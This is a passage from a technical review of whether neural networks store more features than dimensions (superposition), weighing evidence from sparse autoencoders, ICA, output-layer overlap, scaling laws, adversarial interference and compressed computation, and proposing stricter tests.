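Liu and Han also tested selective editing. They removed the $N$ directions most closely tied to one category, such as world news, and checked whether this harmed a probe for that category more than probes for the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when $N$ was small or moderate. With large $N$, the SAEs matched ICA and could surpass it, because removing the same number of directions takes away a much larger share of a small basis than of a large dictionary. They caution against relying on this test alone, since its results can depend on the settings.

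ICA's directions were also easy to describe. Annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components and labeled 127 with high confidence. A second expert wrote new prompts to test those labels, and fully supported 121 and partly supported the other 6.

A method with no more directions than dimensions can therefore match SAEs on benchmarks that people have used to show that SAEs work, so an SAE's success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that features outnumber dimensions. The tie is not much evidence against superposition either, because the eight datasets test a small number of fairly common concepts, and superposition should mostly affect rare ones.

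ICA may also recover more features than it has directions. To match the form of latents, Liu and Han split each component's score $s$ into a positive side, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, and a negative side, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, which can have different labels. This is the decoder for the one-dimensional code $h = f_1 - f_2$. If the two sides of a component carry unrelated features, then a basis of $m$ directions holds up to $2m$ features, and the network uses superposition after all. The annotators labelled only the stronger side of each sampled component, so we can't tell from their audit how often this happens. Labelling both sides would show how often, with little extra work.

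The two methods only partly agree on directions. Liu and Han matched each sampled component with the closest SAE latent in the same layer. The median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, and the best matches reached only about 0.7. If the network had at most $m$ features, and both methods had found them, the similarities should be close to 1. The low similarities count slightly against the version of the no-surplus account in which features lie on rotated axes and are easy to find, but they could equally mean that one of the methods works badly.

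### Sixteen directions for one angle

Even if an overcomplete dictionary needed clearly fewer bits than an orthogonal basis at equal error, it would not follow that the network has more features than dimensions.

If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, a dictionary of 16 evenly spaced directions has one within 11.25 degrees of every point. Reconstructing each point from its nearest direction alone, at the best strength, leaves an average squared error of 0.013. Using only one of two perpendicular axes, with a positive or negative strength, leaves 0.18, because a point can be up to 45 degrees from the nearest axis. With two active entries per point, both methods can reconstruct every point perfectly, but the axes need a dictionary of only 2 directions instead of 16.

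The larger dictionary also has a lower error for the same number of bits. Every point has length 1, so only the direction has to be sent, and 4 bits are enough to name one of 16 directions. An orthogonal code with 4 bits can use 2 for each coordinate, which leaves an error of about 0.04. Its error is higher because it encodes the coordinates separately. The two coordinates of a point on the circle are never both close to zero, but the code still reserves 4 of its 16 messages for points where both are.

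The overcomplete dictionary beats the orthogonal basis on two measures of cost, even though the data contain only one quantity, an angle. The dictionary divides that angle into 16 steps, but 15 or 40 would have worked as well.

A round Gaussian cloud has even less structure than a circle, since it has no features and its points don't lie at a fixed distance from the centre. The table compares the two, with errors given as shares of the total variance.

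| Data | Cost allowed | 16 directions, one active | Two perpendicular axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | One active entry, exact strength | 0.013 | 0.18 |
| Circle | 4 bits | 0.013 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian cloud | One active entry, exact strength | 0.013 | 0.18 |
| Gaussian cloud | 4 bits | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Measured by active entries, the dictionary's advantage over the orthogonal basis is the same on the cloud as on the circle, and it comes entirely from having more directions to choose from. Measured in bits, the dictionary does worse than the basis on the cloud, because it now also needs bits for the distance from the centre. Using 8 directions and putting the spare bit towards the strength only lets it match the basis. A comparison in bits can therefore distinguish a circle from a shapeless cloud, but not one angle from many features.

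#### The circle of weekdays

One such case is the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in language models, along with a circle of months. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that the days lie on the circle in order. If features overlap only because there isn't room to keep them apart, the superposition hypothesis doesn't explain why Tuesday falls between Monday and Wednesday.

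If the days of the week lie at seven points on a circle, an SAE can describe them with seven latents, one active at a time and no error. This counts as superposition under the definition that Shi and colleagues use, with 3.5 features per dimension. The seven directions overlap, but a decoder can recover all seven features because only one day is present at a time. But someone who counts the day of the week as one two-dimensional feature finds no more features than dimensions, and we can't tell from the code's cost or error which way of counting is right.

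Apollo Research generalises the worry with a thought experiment about a space in which the distance between two sentences matches how much they differ in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other boats and near sentences about other blue things, so the space would be full of clusters. If SAE training works something like clustering, it would do well on this space. But the clusters would come from the arrangement of meanings and need not be the parts from which the network builds its activations.

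### Dictionaries of blocks

If some features are planes or curves, a dictionary should represent them more efficiently when its entries are small groups of directions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of this kind. Each group, called a block, has its own $b$ directions, and an active block can use all of them. When $b = 1$, the dictionary consists of single directions, like an ordinary SAE's.

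Blocks save bits because the sender names a whole block at once. Picking 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block has four directions, naming the same 64 directions individually out of 32,768 would take 664 bits. But the sender must give four strengths for each block, even when a feature needs only one. Fel and colleagues add up the bits for block names, strengths, any remaining error above the permitted level, and a share of the dictionary.

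They set the permitted error by measuring how much they could degrade the network's activations before its performance on its own tasks suffered. For DINOv3, a large image model, classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until 20% of the variance was removed, but for depth estimation the limit was about 10%. At both levels of error, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions. At the 20% level, for one of the three types of block dictionary, this was true at every dictionary width and level of sparsity, and the blocks that needed the fewest bits had two to four dimensions. When the researchers allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the blocks effectively used about three on average.

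On artificial data made from lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes, the blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance each shape contributed. A TopK SAE recovered about 53%, because it spread each shape across many latents.

The clearest case in a real network is InceptionV1, an older image model known for neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. Each SAE latent for curves covers a narrow range of orientations, and together the latents cover the full circle, like the 16 directions in the circle example. A single block also covered every orientation, so counting the SAE's latents would give many curve features where one block is enough. The block was more complicated than a plain circle. About 59% of its variance came from a component that circles once as the orientation makes a full turn, 18% from one that circles twice, and 12% from one that circles three times.

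These results support the structured-feature account, at least for vision. Fel and colleagues suggest that the average of three dimensions may reflect the spatial tasks behind DINOv3's representations, so language models could differ. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining encoder design. A TopK SAE activates the same number of latents on every input, which suits a network only if its concepts all have the same number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number of active latents, but they assume that a plane can separate each concept from the rest. An ordinary SAE may therefore do worse in a comparison because its design doesn't match the shape of the features.

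None of this counts against superposition itself. In later experiments on DINOv3, the dictionaries of blocks contained 32,768 directions, many times more than the layer has dimensions. The original question of whether the network needs all the directions now applies to the blocks.

### Stricter tests

A better test has to rule out the cloud, the circle and a set of oblique axes that don't outnumber the dimensions. No single comparison rules out all of these, but three together nearly do.

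Researchers can fit both methods to surrogate data, Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and subtract the SAE's lead on the surrogate from its lead on the real data. The surrogate has no sparse features, so the subtraction removes the advantage of having more directions to choose from. It would completely cancel the SAE's lead on the cloud. The SAE would keep a lead on the circle if the researchers counted bits, and on $m$ sparse features on rotated axes. Any remaining lead shows that the activations have structure beyond their covariance, but doesn't identify that structure.

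**More entries than dimensions.** Comparing an SAE with PCA changes several things at once. A cleaner test compares SAEs of different sizes, from at most $m$ entries to many more, with the same training and the same number of active latents. If the network has at most $m$ features, even at oblique angles, the error should fall little after the dictionary reaches $m$ entries. If it has $5m$ features, the error should keep falling until the dictionary holds them all, then level off.

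On a circle, the error never levels off. Each doubling of the number of directions cuts it to about a quarter, for example from 0.013 with 16 directions to 0.003 with 32. So improvement beyond $m$ entries isn't enough to show superposition, and researchers should look for the point where improvement stops. A long tail of rare features may make that point hard to see. An SAE with too few active latents would also keep gaining from extra entries for common combinations, such as "red triangle", after it had found every feature. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a similar bend in the trade-off between sparsity and error and found none. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

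Suppose researchers learn one direction from inputs that have property A but not B, and another from inputs that have B but not A. If A and B are separate features in the sense of the superposition hypothesis, an input with both should produce the sum of the two contributions. The researchers have to check this on the network's activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe a related property, independent additivity, but any SAE with a linear decoder has it, so finding it in an SAE is not evidence about the network.

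The weekdays would fail this test. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, adding Monday to Thursday gives a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, at less than half the usual distance from the centre. No decoder could reliably recover the two original days from that point. Seven features that shared two dimensions but never occurred together would fail in the same way, so the test is stricter than the formal definition of superposition. That seems reasonable, because a set of properties that never occur together is hard to tell apart from one property with several values.

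Perpendicular features also add correctly, so evidence for superposition requires more directions that add correctly than dimensions they occupy. Even that isn't enough, because combinations of features add correctly too. For example, "red triangle" combines two features, and adding its direction to the direction for "large" gives the right result for a large red triangle. A network with 768 perpendicular features has 294,528 pairs of features, so combinations could outnumber dimensions without superposition. Researchers would need to discard any direction that is the sum of a few others, and any property that never varies independently of the rest. If the remaining directions still outnumbered the dimensions, the case for superposition would be strong.

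The test can cover just part of a layer, since thirty such directions in a 20-dimensional space would be enough to show local superposition. Researchers can find the directions without an SAE by using labelled examples, but they then need labels for inputs that have the properties separately and together. Using SAE latents as candidates removes the need for labels, but a failure could then be due to the SAE. Shi and colleagues ask whether anyone can ever certify from activations alone that a network has more features than dimensions, and the trouble with combinations suggests one reason to doubt it.

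The accounts differ more on these tests than on the usual comparisons.

| Account | Lead after subtracting the surrogate | Widening past $m$ entries | More than $m$ irreducible directions that add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-mismatch | Large | Helps until the dictionary holds every feature | Yes, among the SAE's own latents |
| Optimizer | Smaller than it could be, and larger with better training | Helps less than it could | Yes, but not among the SAE's latents |
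| Objective | Large | Helps even after every feature has an entry | Yes, but not among the SAE's latents |
| Structured-feature | Large, and larger with blocks | Helps without a clear stopping point | Possibly for blocks, but not for directions within one block |
| No-surplus, rotated perpendicular axes | Large | Helps little, except by adding combinations | No |
| No-surplus, no privileged features | Anywhere from none to large | Helps without a clear stopping point | No |

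If an SAE loses to an orthogonal basis, better training might reverse the result, which is why the optimizer row matters. Training can miss a much better dictionary, as it did for Barin-Pacela and colleagues, so an SAE's cost is only an upper limit on the cost of the best overcomplete dictionary. PCA, by contrast, is guaranteed to capture at least as much variance as any other fixed set of perpendicular directions of the same size.

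The existing comparisons change the odds on superposition very little. Suppose an SAE beats PCA at an equal number of active entries with probability 0.95 if superposition holds and 0.85 if it doesn't. The second probability is high because rotated axes, circles and shapeless clouds would also make a win likely. The win raises odds of 4:1 to about 4.5:1. Suppose also that ICA matches SAEs on common concepts with probability 0.5 if superposition holds and 0.7 if it doesn't. That tie lowers the odds to about 3.2:1.

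The test of addition could change the odds much more. Suppose researchers would have a 0.5 probability of finding more than $m$ irreducible directions if the superposition hypothesis is true, and a 0.02 probability if it is false. Finding them would then raise the odds in favor of the hypothesis from 4:1 to 100:1. Not finding them would lower the odds only to about 2:1, because the search is difficult and could easily miss directions that exist.

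## Evidence for superposition that needs no learned dictionary

If researchers could test superposition without SAEs, the poor performance of SAEs would no longer matter to the question. The original case for superposition in real networks did not use them. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that their toy networks had both cleanly interpretable and polysemantic neurons, as real networks do. They also expected features in the first feed-forward layer of a language model to be very sparse, and neurons there are often extremely polysemantic. Finding both clean and polysemantic neurons is slightly better evidence than finding polysemantic neurons alone, because a typical rotation of perpendicular features would leave no clean neurons. But random starting weights can also put several features on some neurons and one on others.

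The theory also makes numerical predictions about how much features overlap and what the overlap does.

### How much overlap the hypothesis requires

If $d$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, and $d$ is larger than $m$, they can't all be perpendicular. The Welch bound, from 1974, gives the least overlap that the closest pair can have:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

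The proof uses the $d \times d$ matrix of dot products between the directions. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues sum to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least $d^2/m$, reached when $m$ of them equal $d/m$. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, so subtracting the diagonal leaves at least $d(d-m)/m$ for the overlaps between different directions. Dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries, $d(d-1)$, gives a minimum for the average squared overlap, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average.

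For five features in two dimensions, the bound is $\sqrt{3/8} \approx 0.61$. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, neighbouring features overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. The pentagon has the smallest possible total squared overlap, 7.5, but its overlaps are unequal in size, so the largest in magnitude exceeds the bound.

In high dimensions the bound is very low. The language model Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. With one direction per token, some pair must overlap by at least 0.015, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. Random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, which is only 3% above the minimum in this case. Features in heavy superposition can therefore be almost perpendicular, so small overlaps are not evidence against the hypothesis. Any set of more than $m$ directions must contain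 some overlap, so finding overlap in such a set doesn't support the hypothesis either. Supporting it also requires showing that the directions belong to features whose values can be recovered.

Some researchers now try to make features closer to perpendicular. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, adding a penalty on the overlaps between latents, and then fine-tuned the model around it. The penalty reduced overlap without making the model worse at school mathematics problems. In one example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman but still reached the right answer, 624.

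This does not show that Gemma's own features are nearly perpendicular. The latents overlapped more without the penalty, and Miller and colleagues altered the model to fit the dictionary. Even if the penalty worked perfectly, these latents would have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.02, because there are 28 of them for each of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

Theory also explains why a network might represent features with overlapping directions. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analysed a small network with an activation function such as $t^3$. With 100 dimensions and a million features, each present in one input in a million, their result implies that overlapping directions can reduce the loss 10,000 times as much as perpendicular ones, ignoring constant factors. The proof makes superposition more plausible in advance,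 but it can't show whether a language model uses it.

### Overlap in the output layer

A language model ends with a matrix that has one row per token. The dot product between a token's row and the final activation is that token's score. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treated tokens as features and their rows as the features' directions, and so measured how much the directions overlap without learning a dictionary.

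They began with a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights. With strong decay, the network stored only the most frequent features, and the loss came from the features it dropped. With weak or negative decay, it stored nearly all of them, and the loss came from interference between them. Interference depends on the squared overlap between features, which is about $1/m$ in a network of width $m$, so the loss halved each time the width doubled. This held for many distributions of feature frequency.

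The two regimes make different predictions for language, where a token's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 stored only as many tokens as it had dimensions. Doubling its width from 768 to 1,536 would reduce the total frequency of the dropped tokens by only 17%. If the model instead stored all the tokens, with overlap, doubling the width should reduce the loss from interference by 50%.

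Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to $1/m^{a}$, where $m$ is the model's width, and found $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. At that rate, doubling the width reduces the second term by 47%, close to the prediction for strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows of the output matrix also fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$.

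The overlap measurement adds almost no evidence, because a matrix of random numbers has the same average squared overlap, so an untrained model would also pass. The exponent is better evidence, but other theories also predict a loss proportional to $1/m$. In one that Liu and colleagues mention, many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, which averages out as the network grows. Wider models are usually deeper too, and to explain an exponent near 1, Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate.

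A deeper limitation is that the vocabulary forces the output layer to score more tokens than it has dimensions. Supporters of the no-surplus account can accept this and still deny that the network stores surplus features elsewhere. As Shi and colleagues note, the analysis did not measure intermediate layers, where researchers usually train SAEs. If an exponent near 1 has probability 0.6 with superposition in those layers and 0.4 without it, finding one would raise the odds of superposition there from 4:1 to 6:1. Varying weight decay in language models of equal width would be a better test. If interference limits these models, those that store less without overlap should have lower loss, as they did in the toy network.

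### Predicting adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack slightly changes an input so that a classifier gives the wrong answer, even though the right answer has not changed. Superposition could make such attacks possible because, if many features overlap slightly with the one that decides the answer, an attacker can nudge all of them at once, and the small interference from each adds up. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

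Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which change should be most effective. Their artificial inputs list the evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input $x$ into a smaller activation $h = Ex$ and scores class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. To shift the answer from class $a$ to class $b$ with the smallest change, an attacker should move the input along

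$$\delta \propto E^\top (w_b - w_a).$$

Training also aligns each class's input direction with its $w_c$, so the attack should change the evidence for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_b - w_a)$.

Such an attack can look odd. For example, suppose five classes are arranged as a pentagon, numbered 0 to 4 in order, and the attacker tries to turn class 0 into class 1.

| Evidence for class | Change in the pentagon | Change with perpendicular directions |
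|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true class) | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1 (the target) | +0.69 | +1 |
| 2 | +1.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.12 | 0 |

The largest changes are to classes 2 and 4, which are irrelevant to the choice between 0 and 1. When the directions are perpendicular, the attacker can only lower the evidence for class 0 and raise it for class 1. A change large enough to switch the network's answer then also changes the correct answer, so it isn't an adversarial attack.

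Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by a standard search algorithm. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

Both results are weaker than they look. The search algorithm follows the gradient of the network's loss, and in a linear network the formula for $\delta$ is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so the algorithm would match the formula however the directions were arranged. A network with a dimension for every class can solve this task almost perfectly, which leaves an attacker no mistakes to exploit.

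Two of their other experiments test the mechanism better. In one, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class. In the other, they trained networks from different random seeds and tried each network's attacks on the others. 98% of attacks transferred when correlations in the data pushed the networks towards the same arrangement of directions, but only 5% did when the features were independent and the arrangements differed. The tasks had the same form, so the result links the attacks to how the directions overlap.

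Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, each with a narrow layer before the output, on real images. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised it for "ship". Across attacks on images from ten classes, the effects on classes other than the original and the target correlated with the overlaps in the output layer at 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and at 0.16 when it had 10.

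Part of this follows from arithmetic. With 2 dimensions, two numbers determine all ten scores, so any attack that moves the activation roughly from "truck" towards "car" must also move the other scores in a pattern set by the overlaps. The narrow layer also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89% to 59%. Without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay lowered the network's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

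These experiments show that superposition can make a network vulnerable, and Stevinson and colleagues claim no more than that. The experiments don't show that vulnerable networks use superposition, since attacks can exploit other weaknesses. In every experiment, the researchers chose the number of classes and knew which directions to measure.

### Counting features through a dictionary

If superposition caused vulnerability to adversarial attacks in general, training a network to resist those attacks should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that features in ordinary toy networks overlapped about twice as much as in networks trained to resist attacks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that such training can instead increase the number of features, at least when the task is easy and the network has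 spare capacity.

The second result depends on an SAE. Its measure starts from each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activity, and calculates the number of effective features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

If 16 latents are equally active, $F$ is 16. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 is supposed to mean that the network has more features than neurons.

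The measure can overstate or understate superposition. An SAE that divides a circle in two dimensions among 16 latents gives a value of 8, although the circle stores only one angle. Now suppose a network stores 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, an SAE finds all of them, and each feature's share of the activity is proportional to one over its rank. Then $F$ is about 180 and the value is 0.9, so the network appears to have no superposition.

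On toy networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true values, so it may still be useful for comparing similar networks. It also gave values of at most 1 for networks trained to run certain algorithms, where features are rarely absent and theory predicts little superposition. But it can't serve as independent evidence about superposition, because any fault in the SAE affects the count. Gorton and Lewis's evidence about a larger image network has the same weakness because, according to Shi and colleagues, it relies on how well SAEs reconstruct the network's activations.

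### Word pairs spread over neurons

Researchers can use labelled examples to look for superposition in a language model without an SAE. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used 21 pairs of words that mean something different together than apart, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They searched the early layers of Pythia 1B for neurons that respond to the pair but not to other pairs containing only one of the two words. For every pair, they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly.

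These neurons also respond to unrelated phrases, so no single neuron can identify a pair, but several together can. Shi and colleagues describe one case in which the sum of three neurons' activations separated the target almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition in a real language model.

The near-miss pairs are a good control, because they rule out neurons that merely respond to "social" or to "security". But a rotated set of perpendicular features would also spread each pair over several neurons. The neurons might also respond to simpler properties that occur together only in the right pair. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that proving superposition by counting would take more features than neurons, and 21 pairs are far too few. Still, word pairs are easy to list by the thousand, so they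 are promising candidates for such a count.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network has to compute new features as well as store old ones, and it might use shared neurons for the computation too. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, designed a network that computes with shared neurons without error. Each output indicates whether two particular inputs are both present. The number of neurons needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of outputs, so a million outputs would need on the order of a thousand neurons, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this gap that networks probably face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible.

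The best-known example of a network that seemed to learn to compute more functions than it had neurons turned out to have another explanation. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. It seemed to do this because its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a flaw in the training target. The network received its inputs through a random embedding whose directions were not quite perpendicular, and a connection around the neurons carried the resulting mixture to the output. In effect the network was learning

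$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf,$$

where $M$ is a matrix of small accidental overlaps. The network could lower its loss by fitting the $Mf$ term instead of computing extra ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues removed $M$, the advantage disappeared, and the network's neurons had mostly lined up with the 50 directions in which $M$ was strongest. They did not fully explain the trained network, because a solution built from $M$ alone had a similar pattern of losses but did not match the network's own.

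A later experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which Shi and colleagues review, used the corrected target. With the usual squared error, the network computed only 50 of the 100 functions. When the researchers raised errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors evenly over all 100. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. Moving one function's pattern of neuron activity to another function's neurons changed the output as expected, so the shared neurons did compute the functions.

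This small network is unusually informative because the researchers knew every function it could compute and could count how many it did. With the same neurons and the same target, it computed as many functions as it had neurons under one loss and twice as many under another. Sparse inputs and too few neurons therefore don't guarantee that a network will compute in superposition. Language models train on a different loss from both, so we can't infer from this experiment which result to expect from them.

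### Results that would count against superposition

A similar count in a larger network could refute the hypothesis for that network. Researchers would choose a list of features, a layer, a type of decoder and an acceptable error, then divide the number of recoverable features by the number of dimensions, a measure that Shi and colleagues propose. A ratio above 1 would establish superposition for those features.

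The network must also use the features attributed to it. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a linear readout of a suitable random layer can detect whether any two inputs are both present. A probe could therefore find thousands of word pairs in a layer even if the network doesn't use them. To rule this out, researchers would have to change each feature in the activation and check that the output changes accordingly.

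A ratio below 1 is harder to interpret, because the list may leave features out. Researchers would need a task whose features they can list completely, and networks of several widths. Suppose they train networks with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions on a task that requires 1,000 rare features. If each network used only about as many features as it had dimensions, however they trained it, superposition would be absent where it should be most useful. They would also have to show that no permitted decoder could recover more features, since one failed attempt might be due to a poor decoder.

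Interference provides a separate test, and it doesn't require a complete list. Reading an activation along the direction of feature $j$ gives

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \,(w_i \cdot w_j),$$

so every other active feature adds an error equal to its strength times its overlap with $j$. If two features overlap by 0.3 and both have strength 1, each should read 1.3 when they occur together. Researchers can learn the directions from labelled inputs, as in the test of addition, and check whether the errors match these predictions.

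Overlap alone does not prove that there are more features than dimensions. Two features 60 degrees apart in a plane interfere if researchers read each along its own direction, but not if they read each at right angles to the other. In $m$ dimensions, a linear readout can remove the interference this way for up to $m$ features, provided none of their directions is a linear combination of the rest. Once independent features outnumber dimensions, no linear readout can remove all the interference. The useful measurement is therefore the error that remains after fitting the best linear readout on plenty of data.

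Mistakes by the network itself would be even more convincing evidence, because later layers might remove the interference before it does any harm. But a network might confuse cats with dogs either because their directions overlap or because cats look like dogs. Comparing copies of the network trained from different seeds would help separate these explanations. If a pair of features overlaps in one copy but not in another, only the first copy should make extra mistakes when both features are present. Stevinson and colleagues applied much the same logic to artificial data in their transfer experiment.

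If errors on features that occur together were unrelated to their overlaps, the hypothesis would no longer explain how sharing dimensions harms the network's accuracy. In that case, the features might not be single directions with strengths that add, or the network might not be storing them in the layer being tested.

None of the studies discussed here measured whether a language model's errors on co-occurring features follow the predicted interference. Shi and colleagues also found no trained network with a reported ratio of recoverable features to dimensions that stated the list, decoder and tolerance. So the hypothesis has not yet undergone the tests it could most clearly fail. If a complete count at several widths had a 0.1 probability of stopping at the number of dimensions when superposition holds, and a 0.9 probability when it doesn't, a count that stopped there would change odds of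 4:1 in favour of superposition to 9:4 against.
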